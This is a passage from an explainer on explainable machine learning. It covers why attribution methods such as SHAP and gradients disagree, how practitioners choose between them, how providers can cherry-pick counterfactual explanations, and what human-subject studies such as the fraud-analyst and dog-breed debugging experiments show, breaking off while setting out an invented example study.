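A developer can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct explanations. For g(x) = 4x − 3x² at x = 1, SHAP gives +1 from reference 0 and the gradient gives −2, and both are right. If she reads both as predictions of what happens when x rises slightly, they contradict each other. Running the model at x = 1.1 shows that the output falls, but the SHAP score is still correct because it compares x = 1 with x = 0.

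## How practitioners choose when explanations disagree

Two conflicting explanations can both be correct if they answer different questions, so a practitioner choosing between them needs to decide which question matters. Few practitioners seem to do this. Most of the evidence comes from one small experiment and one small survey, and in both, people mostly relied on a method's reputation or on convenience.

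### Choosing between two charts

Krishna and colleagues, who devised the six measures of disagreement, also tested how 25 people choose between conflicting explanations (24 in the introduction to their 2022 version). Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and twelve were data scientists and engineers at three companies. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work.

Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts explaining predictions by the neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk ratings. The charts in each pair explained the same prediction using two of the six methods from the earlier experiments. Participants had a one-line summary of each method and a link to its paper. They said how far the two charts agreed and, unless the charts agreed completely, which one they would rely on, with "it depends" as an option.

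For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the two rankings matched most closely. In 68 percent of cases, participants still judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed.

When the charts disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 percent of the time. They answered "it depends" in 38 percent of cases, so a method of average popularity would have been chosen about 31 percent of the time. Industry participants chose KernelSHAP more often (80 percent) than academics did (60 percent).

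Participants explained their choices in their own words. The most common reason (33 percent) was that a method had better theory behind it or a newer paper. Almost as many answers (32 percent) said that one explanation fitted intuition better, and 23 percent said that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data. People in industry appealed to theory more often than academics did, while academics appealed more often to intuition. (The published breakdown for tabular data is 7.5 percent among academics and 26 percent in industry, which is hard to reconcile with 23 percent overall.)

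Some of these reasons have some basis. Several COMPAS features, such as sex, take only two values in the data, and a gradient means little for a feature that can't change gradually. Han and colleagues recommend LIME or KernelSHAP over gradients for such features. But people gave suitability for tabular data as their main reason for choosing KernelSHAP and for choosing LIME, so it can't settle a disagreement between those two. Strong theory doesn't settle much either. Integrated gradients has good mathematical properties, but they don't make it the right method for a developer who wants to know what a small change to an input would do.

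One participant gave the most useful reply in the study, saying that the choice would depend on whether the aim was to compare the defendant with some baseline individual or to understand how the network behaves close to the defendant's record. SHAP and integrated gradients suit the first aim, and plain gradients suit the second. Other participants would have asked an expert, combined the two charts or picked neither.

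Krishna and colleagues' paper is best known for the finding that 86 percent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or didn't know how to resolve them. That figure comes from 14 people's answers to a closing question about their everyday work. Seven described a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve disagreements, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Twelve out of 14 is a large majority, but Krishna and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as 86 percent of the respondents in the online study, which had 25. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say only that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

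The experiment also didn't let participants run the network on an altered record, and one complained of not seeing the feature values. The results therefore show which method people choose when they have only its reputation and a chart. Practitioners with access to the model could make a better-informed choice, although only two of the 14 described doing so.

### What practitioners look for in a method

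Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Many of the questions allowed more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
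| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used quantitative measures to evaluate explanations | 35.3% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Found the methods significantly or moderately helpful | 76.5% |

Choosing a popular method can be reasonable, since other users will have found many of the bugs in its software. But a method's popularity also attracts new users, which makes it more popular still. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) reports 6 million downloads of the SHAP package in 30 days, against 350,000 for LIME. Someone who chooses by popularity will nearly always choose SHAP, whatever they want to know about the model.

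Three-quarters of the respondents found the methods helpful, although nearly half didn't know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Some of those who found them helpful were probably right, because an explanation can lead a developer to a faulty column even if she never measures its quality. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

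People's sense that an explanation helped them is also weak evidence that it did. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged a language model's answers and rated whether the accompanying explanations helped them understand how the model had reached those answers. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated independently of the model's reasoning, and the lowest to the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. The more convincing people found an explanation, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. The participants were judging answers, not debugging a model, but a developer who picks the explanation that feels most helpful takes the same risk.

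### Going by intuition

A developer who chooses the explanation that fits her intuition loses little if the model works as she thinks. But if the model has a fault, a faithful explanation will probably look strange, and she will reject it in favour of one that doesn't show the fault. At the bank, she would trust a chart that attributed the network's prediction to late payments over one that attributed it to the application number, even if the network used the number.

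One participant in the choice study preferred the gradient explanation because it gave positive scores to features that seemed relevant to predicting reoffending, such as the number of earlier crimes. But the network had learned to predict the rating that COMPAS gave, and COMPAS might use those features badly or hardly at all, so an intuition about who reoffends couldn't show which explanation described the network.

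In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's beliefs rather than by whether the reasoning holds up. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) shows that this bias can significantly change the results when people evaluate explanations of language-processing models, whether by predicting a model's output or by picking the better of two models.

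In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed 41 domain experts different explanations of the same black-box model. The experts found the model untrustworthy, but two of the three explanations led them to trust it. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation they saw. Warning them that the explanations were only correlational did not prevent the mistake.

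Intuition is still useful because developers find many faults when an explanation clashes with their expectations. But then the explanation that looks wrong is the one worth investigating.

### Picking a convenient explanation

The people who choose an explanation sometimes benefit from a particular choice. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) adopts a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. A data scientist debugging her own company's model wants the same thing as her colleagues, so having several explanations can only help her. A bank answering a customer who suspects discrimination may prefer an explanation that keeps it out of court. It can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gets such an explanation, which will still be technically correct.

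Goethals and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a model refused credit. They ran a set of counterfactual programs on the application. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. They conclude that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching programs, but for this applicant that is true only because of the program that changed all 14. Leaving sex out would have been much easier, since seven of the eight programs that found an answer left it out.

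Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define a cherry-picked explanation as one that does not rank first under the provider's own rule. In their example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000, which changes two features. She would also have got it at 31 with a permanent job paying €26,000, which changes three. A bank that prefers explanations with the fewest changes should give her the first explanation, which mentions gender.

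The bank can avoid this by announcing a different rule afterwards. If it rescales the features and measures the distance between the real and altered applications, the answer that doesn't mention gender is slightly closer (1.025 against 1.044). Both rules are in common use, so an auditor who learns only the second would notice nothing wrong.

Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect when a provider had deliberately picked which counterfactual to show, even with full access to the explanation procedure. Valid counterfactuals for the same person vary so much that deliberate picking is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The researchers therefore recommend that providers fix and standardise the procedure in advance instead of relying on auditors to catch abuses later.

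### Showing people both sides

If choosing one explanation is risky, practitioners could show people the conflict. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tried this in *Dissenting Explanations* with 178 members of the public, who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. A simple classifier made a prediction for each review and got eight wrong. One group saw only the predictions, and another also saw the words that LIME scored as supporting them. A third group saw this explanation and the opposite prediction from a neural network, with its own highlighted words. A fourth saw the words for and against the prediction, all taken from the simple classifier.

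People who saw the opposing explanation followed the classifier's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting one. They also followed them less often than the fourth group did, so the reduction came from the second model's disagreement, not just the extra information. They reported the lowest trust in the predictions.

Participants' overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Reingold and colleagues present this as a success, because people relied on the classifier less without losing accuracy. But a person who stops copying eight wrong answers and keeps copying the right ones should become more accurate. The dissent may therefore have led people to give up about as many right answers as wrong ones, although groups of about 45 are too small to rule out a modest gain or loss. The dissenting network was wrong on every review the classifier got right, and people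 had no good way to tell which of the two was right.

Conflicting explanations can also discourage people from acting. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a study in which learning science experts saw pairs of models that gave different explanations of a student. The more the explanations differed, the fewer models the experts trusted and the fewer features they used when planning how to help the student. Trust fell most when only one explanation listed reasons that were easy to act on, so the experts may have been reacting partly to that difference.

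Both experiments compared one model with another, not two methods that disagree about the same model. Unlike the participants, a developer whose methods disagree can run the model again.

### Six responses to one refusal

Suppose the developer at the bank has to explain why the network gave a score of 0.55 to an applicant who needed more than 0.70. The applicant has three late payments, uses 80 percent of her credit limit and earns $40,000. She wants to know what counted against her and what she could change.

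Suppose also that the network follows a simple rule, which the developer doesn't know. The score starts at 0.70 and falls by 0.05 for each late payment and by 0.01 for each percentage point of credit use between 40 and 60 percent. Credit use above 60 percent doesn't lower it further. The score rises by 0.005 for each $1,000 of income. The applicant's score is 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.55. The average customer has 0.6 late payments, earns $36,000, loses 0.10 for credit use and scores 0.75.

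The developer runs three methods:

| Feature | SHAP, compared with the average customer | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −0.12 | −0.05 per payment | −0.15 |
| Credit use | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | +0.02 | +0.005 per $1,000 | +0.20 |

SHAP suggests that credit use was almost as damaging as the late payments, while the other methods give it no weight. Gradient times input gives income the largest score.

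She could begin by checking whether the methods calculate the same quantity. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to five choices: what counts as an absent feature, which reference to use, what path to follow from the reference to the input, how to alter the input, and how to pass credit back through a network's layers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices and argue that asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question. In this case the methods don't contradict each other, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average customer, while the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which is zero above 60 percent.

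The check takes little effort and should come first, but it leaves the developer with three correct answers when the applicant wants one. It also requires knowledge that many practitioners lack. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, about half of the data scientists didn't understand what the scores on a chart represented. A bank that wanted to hide something could choose the settings that suited it and then fill in the checklist honestly.

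Averaging explanations is reasonable when they estimate the same quantity with random error, as when a developer runs LIME ten times on the same record with the same settings. SHAP and gradient times input measure different quantities, so averaging them hides the reason they disagree. Averaging their scores for the applicant gives −0.135 for late payments, +0.11 for income and −0.05 for credit use. Credit use now ranks last, and averaging the ranks instead gives the same order. SHAP's scores add up to the −0.20 gap between the applicant and the average customer, but the averaged scores add up to −0.075, which doesn't correspond to anything.

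A bank could also train the network so that the methods agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement to the usual training objective, so the network minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two methods,

where λ sets how much agreement counts and the disagreement term falls as the scores from the two methods become more correlated. They used gradients and integrated gradients as the pair. On data about Californian housing, the pairwise rank agreement between the two rose from 87 to 96 percent on new cases. It also rose from 56 to 79 percent between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training hadn't targeted. On a dataset about electricity, the network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. It stayed more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets in the study.

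Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that if the methods agree, it matters less which one a practitioner picks. They also admit that agreement doesn't itself make a model more interpretable, and that training for agreement may push the network towards a linear model. They describe integrated gradients as an average of slopes. The version that also multiplies by the distance from the reference disagrees with plain gradients even on a linear model, as it did on the lender's formula. Training for agreement would push the bank's network to straighten its curve, which is flat above 60 percent. If the risk of default really does level off there, the straightened network would misjudge some customers for the sake of matching explanations. It would also be a different network from the one that refused the applicant.

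Rudin would have the bank use an inherently interpretable model from the start. The rule in this example is additive, so a GAM could represent it exactly. The developer would see the credit-use curve fall between 40 and 60 percent and then stay flat, without needing any of the three methods. For tabular data like the bank's, this is probably the best of the six responses if the bank can still choose its model. The approach is unavailable for language models, and Schwarzschild and colleagues note that some critics think it loses too much accuracy in other cases.

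Even when a model is readable, which reason comes first can depend on the comparison group. Compared with the average customer, the applicant lost 0.12 for late payments and 0.10 for credit use. Compared with a customer who has the same income but no late payments and low credit use, she lost 0.15 for late payments and 0.20 for credit use, so the order reverses. The bank has to choose a group, and the advice of Hinns and colleagues applies here too. If the bank fixes the group before it looks at any refusals, it can't pick the order that suits it.

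The developer could instead choose the method that does best on the task. In their journal version, Krishna and colleagues similarly suggest defining the goal of the explanation and then picking the method that meets it best. The developer can test the methods on the applicant's question about what to change. With no late payments, the network gives 0.70, just short of approval. With credit use of 60 percent it still gives 0.55, but at 40 percent it gives 0.75 and the bank lends. SHAP gave credit use a large score and the gradient gave it zero, so SHAP was the better guide. If the applicant had asked whether paying off a small part of her balance would help, the gradient would have been the better guide, because it correctly shows no effect.

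Once the developer has run these tests, though, she has answered the applicant's question without choosing a method. This is easy with three features, but with 200 she would need an explanation to decide which to try first. She could then judge the methods by how quickly they led her to a change that worked. General-purpose faithfulness scores are a poor substitute for this test because the metrics also disagree with one another, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports for tabular data.

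Finally, the developer could treat the disagreement as information, which she would lose by averaging the methods or picking one. SHAP gives credit use −0.10 and the gradient gives it zero, so credit use matters when she compares the applicant with other customers but not when it changes slightly. This suggests a flat stretch in the network's response, which she could confirm by plotting the score against credit use. She could then tell the applicant that a small reduction would not help but a large one would get her the loan. She could also investigate whether the risk really levels off at 60 percent or whether the bank had too few heavy borrowers for the network to learn from.

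*XALIGN*, a tool by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, compares scores from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME with counts of the decision rules inside a random forest. On the German Credit data, all the methods agreed about loan duration and loan size. For applicants with other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed with each other but not with the rules, so the researchers advise caution about that feature.

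The example also shows how easily people can misread a disagreement. TreeSHAP and LIME gave some older age groups negative scores where KernelSHAP's were close to zero, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that the effect of age is weak or sensitive to the method. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so a gap between them more likely comes from the sampling or the settings. The conflict with the rules may not be real either. The tool counts the rules that mention a value, which measures neither how many applicants those rules affect nor how large the effect is.

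Three specialists tried the tool on weather data. All expected it to help them avoid trusting a model too much, but two were unsure whether they understood why the model had made its predictions. The meteorologist, who had no background in explanation methods, found it harder than the others to connect the rules with the scores. The sessions recorded the specialists' opinions of the tool but didn't test whether it helped them find a fault.

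## Testing explanation tools with people

To learn whether a tool such as XALIGN helps people, researchers have to measure how well people do a task with and without it. The result depends heavily on who takes part and what the task is.

### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels:

| Level | Who does what | What it can establish | Cost |
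|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do their real job, or part of it | Whether explanations improve the work | High: experts are scarce and expensive |
| Human-grounded | Other people, often members of the public, do a simplified task | Whether people understand an explanation, and which kind they understand best | Moderate: participants are easier to find and cheaper to pay |
| Functionally grounded | A program calculates a score, with nobody taking part | Whether explanations have a property that researchers believe to be useful | Low |

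At the bank, developers in an application-grounded test might look for faults in the loan network with and without SHAP. In a human-grounded test, students might guess which applicants the network would approve. A functionally grounded test might count the features in each explanation, or change the top-ranked feature and measure how far the score moves.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several tasks for the middle level. People can pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation). The two simulation tasks measure simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's behaviour. For tests with real users, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the tool's explanations with ones that people have written. For example, if a colleague's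 two-line note helps a developer more than a SHAP chart does, the chart could be improved.

Automated tests are less expensive than experiments with people, but they depend on the results of those experiments. For example, a program that counts features will give short explanations a good score. That score matters only if somebody has shown that short explanations help people. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose collecting this knowledge in a large table, with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measure of people's performance in each cell. They admit that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

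### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models either classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted incomes from the census data that Kaur and colleagues also used. The researchers assigned each student at random to one kind of data and one of five sources of explanation:

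- LIME
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word
- a decision-boundary method, which shows a series of small edits that end by changing the prediction
- Prototype, a model that classifies each case by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one
- all four together

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's prediction, and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which kept students from doing well just by working out the right answers.

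Before seeing explanations, students answered about 63 percent of the review questions and 71 percent of the income questions correctly. LIME raised accuracy on the income questions by 11 points, and Prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by nearly 10 points. No other method clearly helped. Combining all four methods raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the review questions and 0.3 points on the income questions, gains that could easily be due to chance.

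Even the two positive results need replicating. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, one for each combination of method, data type and test type. If no method had any effect, about one in 20 would still pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and two did. The Prototype students also predicted a different model from everyone else, since Prototype is itself the classifier. No group saw the examples twice without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains, though most methods produced so little change that practice probably had little effect.

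An explanation can be useless for predicting a model's output, as one of the film reviews shows. The review called a film "bittersweet", and the model rated the review positive. Anchor gave that single word as its rule. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied, and students could not tell from it that the model would now rate the review negative.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the prediction. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to accuracy. Students rated the combination of all four methods among the best, although it hardly helped them.

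### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Predicting a model's output is a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for real work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to real decisions.

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each one, a simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. For each participant, the AI explained half of its answers by showing four photographs of plates it had classed as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had detected.

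In the proxy task, 183 online workers predicted the AI's answer. They got 64 percent right with either kind of explanation, and 62 percent said they preferred to use the AI that showed photographs. In the other experiment, 102 online workers judged the plates themselves, 65 of them with help from the AI's answers and explanations. In that experiment, 63 percent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 percent trusted it more.

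The explanations people preferred did not help them perform better. When the AI was wrong, people judged 63 percent of the plates correctly with the photographs but only 48 percent with the ingredients. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither proxy tasks nor stated preferences predict performance on real decisions. The evidence against preferences is stronger. Workers on the proxy task happened to prefer the photographs, which were better for catching the AI's errors, but their accuracy on that task showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation.

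People with no AI got 46 percent right, people who saw only its answers got 68 percent, and people who also saw explanations got 74 percent. The explanations seem to have helped, but people who saw them still did no better than the AI alone, since copying all of its answers would have scored 75 percent.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal, because people have to study the explanations to predict an AI's answer but can skip them when making their own decision. The researchers also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while they made the same decisions. Eight preferred the photographs, as the workers on the proxy task did. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations, in which case a standard way of watching users at work can change the result. The 11 participants may also have differed from the online workers.

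The 2026 experiment on false trust described earlier showed a similar mismatch between liking and performance with a language model's explanations.

### Fraud analysts at work

Few experiments have tested explanations on professionals doing their own jobs. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three analysts who review purchases for an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each purchase for fraud risk, and the analysts review the uncertain cases.

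The analysts first judged 200 purchases from the customer's details and history alone, then 200 more with the model's score as well, and then 300 with explanations from each of LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest scores. The researchers picked the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but new purchases. They kept the real fraud rate of 15 percent, used 500 purchases for each condition, and let analysts pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also added two placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as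 the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per purchase, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Seconds per purchase, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Details and model score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
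| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7 | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

The last column is the measure that Amarasinghe and colleagues consider most important, because accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. They assume that blocking an honest purchase costs the retailer 0.8 times its value, since the customer may give up or never return, and that letting a fraud through costs three times its value. They count an approved honest purchase as worth four times its value, to include the customer's expected future business.

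Suppose analysts review 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Someone who approves everything is right 85 percent of the time, more often than any group in the table. But the 15 frauds cost the retailer $4,500, which is 13 percent of the $34,000 in possible revenue from the 85 honest purchases. The analysts lost a smaller share in every condition.

With this measure and the real fraud rate, explanations gave no detectable benefit over the score alone. They slowed the analysts down by 6 to 16 seconds per purchase, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations, even though the analysts rated the placebos poorly. The analysts also felt more confident with the real explanations. They were sure of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 percent with only the score, but LIME's losses were the largest in the table (though not by a statistically significant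 margin).

Jesus and colleagues found that explanations recovered part of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the model's score, but the gain was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described that gain as significant, so they overstate the change when they call their own conclusions drastically different. The more striking reversal is in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. The analysts may have expected fraud to be rare, as it is at work, which would have made them less accurate on an artificial sample with 50 percent fraud.

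Each experiment had only three participants, who went through the conditions in a fixed order, so the effects of practice and of the explanations are hard to separate. SHAP was the first explanation shown in the second experiment, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts later got better at ignoring explanations. The analysts were judging individual purchases, and SHAP might still be useful to a developer looking for a fault in the fraud model.

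### Spotting a defective model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used a task closer to the developer's job. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs for recognising dog breeds. Each tester saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three gradient-based methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

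One of the five models was sound and the other four had faults. The researchers trained the first faulty model on photographs whose backgrounds revealed the answer and the second on wrong labels. They reset part of the third model's weights and tested the fourth on breeds it had not been trained on.

Testers rejected the models with wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong. With the background model, the heatmaps were the main clue. They highlighted the background, and most testers noticed that the highlighted area wasn't where they had expected. Even so, the median rating was 2 with two of the methods and 3 with the other, and some testers recommended the model. All the testers saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps helped.

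Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the others nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training examples, results from a method called TCAV, or only the predictions. With TCAV, the user names a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how far a prediction depends on it. The table shows the median ratings:

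| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. This makes sense because TCAV can expose a fault only if the user thinks to test for it. Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the faulty model 3, while people without explanations rated it 4. The explanations seem to have made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Differences of one point deserve caution, though, because people who had a warning but no explanations rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, probably by chance.

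Adebayo and colleagues also measured false alarms without using people. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model trained on the images would learn to rely on the tag. They then gave tagged X-rays to a model that ignored tags. Its heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated images typically score below 0.1. A developer looking at those heatmaps could easily have concluded that the model relied on the tag.

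*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this work and argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown faults of this kind. Both could be right, since an explanation can contain a clue that people miss.

### How rare these tests are

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers that mention explainable AI or similar terms in the title or abstract. A second search picked out 253 that also mentioned tests with people, and the researchers read these themselves. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no test with people, and 128 (0.7 percent of the original total) had one.

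The figure is almost certainly too low. The second search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It didn't include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. The search would also have missed the fraud study by Jesus and colleagues and the food study by Buçinca and colleagues, because their abstracts contain no matching phrase. Suh and colleagues answer that even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only 7 percent.

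The higher figure mentioned earlier, 11 percent of 617 papers, comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who looked only at machine-learning conferences. They note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences. The figure also depends on how accurately a language model labelled the papers. The researchers checked only 25 of its answers, drawn from 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies. If the model had wrongly labelled just 5 percent of the papers without a user study as having one, nearly half of the 11 percent would be mistakes.

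An older survey cited by Suh and colleagues covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included tests with users. The true share at such conferences is probably between a tenth and a fifth. The share was also low in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of practitioners, where four of the 34 respondents (11.8 percent) had run a user study of the explanations in their project.

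Many of the existing tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with a clearly worse one.

### The case for testing without people

Researchers have good reasons to avoid testing with people. To compare three methods on one model, Amarasinghe and colleagues needed professional analysts to judge 3,500 purchases. With a program, researchers can score thousands of explanations without paying anybody, and they can run it again each time they change a method. AI agents can also stand in for people in some tests, at lower cost.

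A stronger reason is that users can't see whether an explanation is faithful, as the postcode example showed. Researchers can check by altering a feature and seeing how the score changes. Adebayo and colleagues could tell that the heatmaps for their sound X-ray model were misleading, but only because they had built the model and checked that it ignored the tag.

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue for testing the parts of an explanation tool separately. Tests without people should check the algorithm that produces the scores, and user studies should check how the tool presents them. If a SHAP chart fails to help developers, separate tests could show whether the scores were wrong or the chart was confusing.

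Faithfulness tests and user studies measure different things, so neither can replace the other. A faithfulness test can show that −0.12 is an accurate account of the network, but not whether a developer who reads it will do anything useful. A user study can show that a tool helps people, but not that its explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do well in a user study. It makes sense to run faithfulness tests first, drop the methods that fail, and save people's time for the rest.

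Sokol and Vogt go further and suggest that counterfactual methods may need only tests without people, because earlier studies have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly on people. That is hard to reconcile with the fraud experiments, in which the same analysts and explanation methods produced different results when the mix of purchases and the measure of success changed. Moshkovitz and colleagues more cautiously propose that researchers replace a user study with an automatic score only after checking that, for the particular task, methods with better scores also lead to better results for people. For example, a faithfulness score would be a poor substitute if the methods that scored best didn't help developers find more faults.

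### A study of a debugging tool

Suppose the bank wants to know whether SHAP charts help data scientists find faults in loan models. It could recruit 120 data scientists and divide them at random into three groups of 40. Everyone gets the same six models, with their training data, their accuracy figures and a notebook for running them on altered records.

**Planted faults.** Three of the models are sound and three have a fault:

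- Someone has filled in missing ages with the average age, 38.
- The application number predicts defaults, because of how one branch filed its paperwork.
- One branch has recorded monthly incomes in a column meant for yearly incomes.

The bank should leave out faults that make the predictions obviously wrong, since the dog-breed testers caught those without help from the heatmaps. It should also check that each fault affects the model's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding the irrelevant signal to new images, and counted a model as faulty only if more than 85 percent of its predictions changed to the expected answer, and as sound only if fewer than 10 percent did. The bank could take refused applicants, change only their application numbers, and count how many the model now approves. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a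 shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models, which would reduce this work for researchers.

One group gets no explanation tool, and another gets SHAP charts. The third gets a placebo, which looks like a SHAP chart but explains a different, sound model. The placebo is necessary because having any chart may make people look harder or feel that they understand more. A placebo with random or irrelevant features would be too easy to recognise as fake, as the fraud analysts' low ratings suggest. The bank tells all three groups that some of the models have faults but doesn't say what kind, because a warning about a particular signal can change the result.

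**Measures.** Participants decide whether they would release each model and, if not, describe what is wrong. Two graders mark the answers without knowing which group each participant is in. A fault counts as found only if the participant identifies it, which is stricter than the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, where any sign of suspicion counted. Rejecting a model with no planted fault counts as a false alarm unless the graders confirm that it has a real problem. The notebook records the time spent on each model. To encourage careful work, participants earn a bonus for every fault they find and lose part of it for every false alarm.

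Each group reviews 120 faulty models and 120 sound ones. If people find 40 percent of the faults without SHAP and 60 percent with it, a study of this size has about a four in five chance of detecting the difference, as long as each person's results are only loosely related to one another. Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

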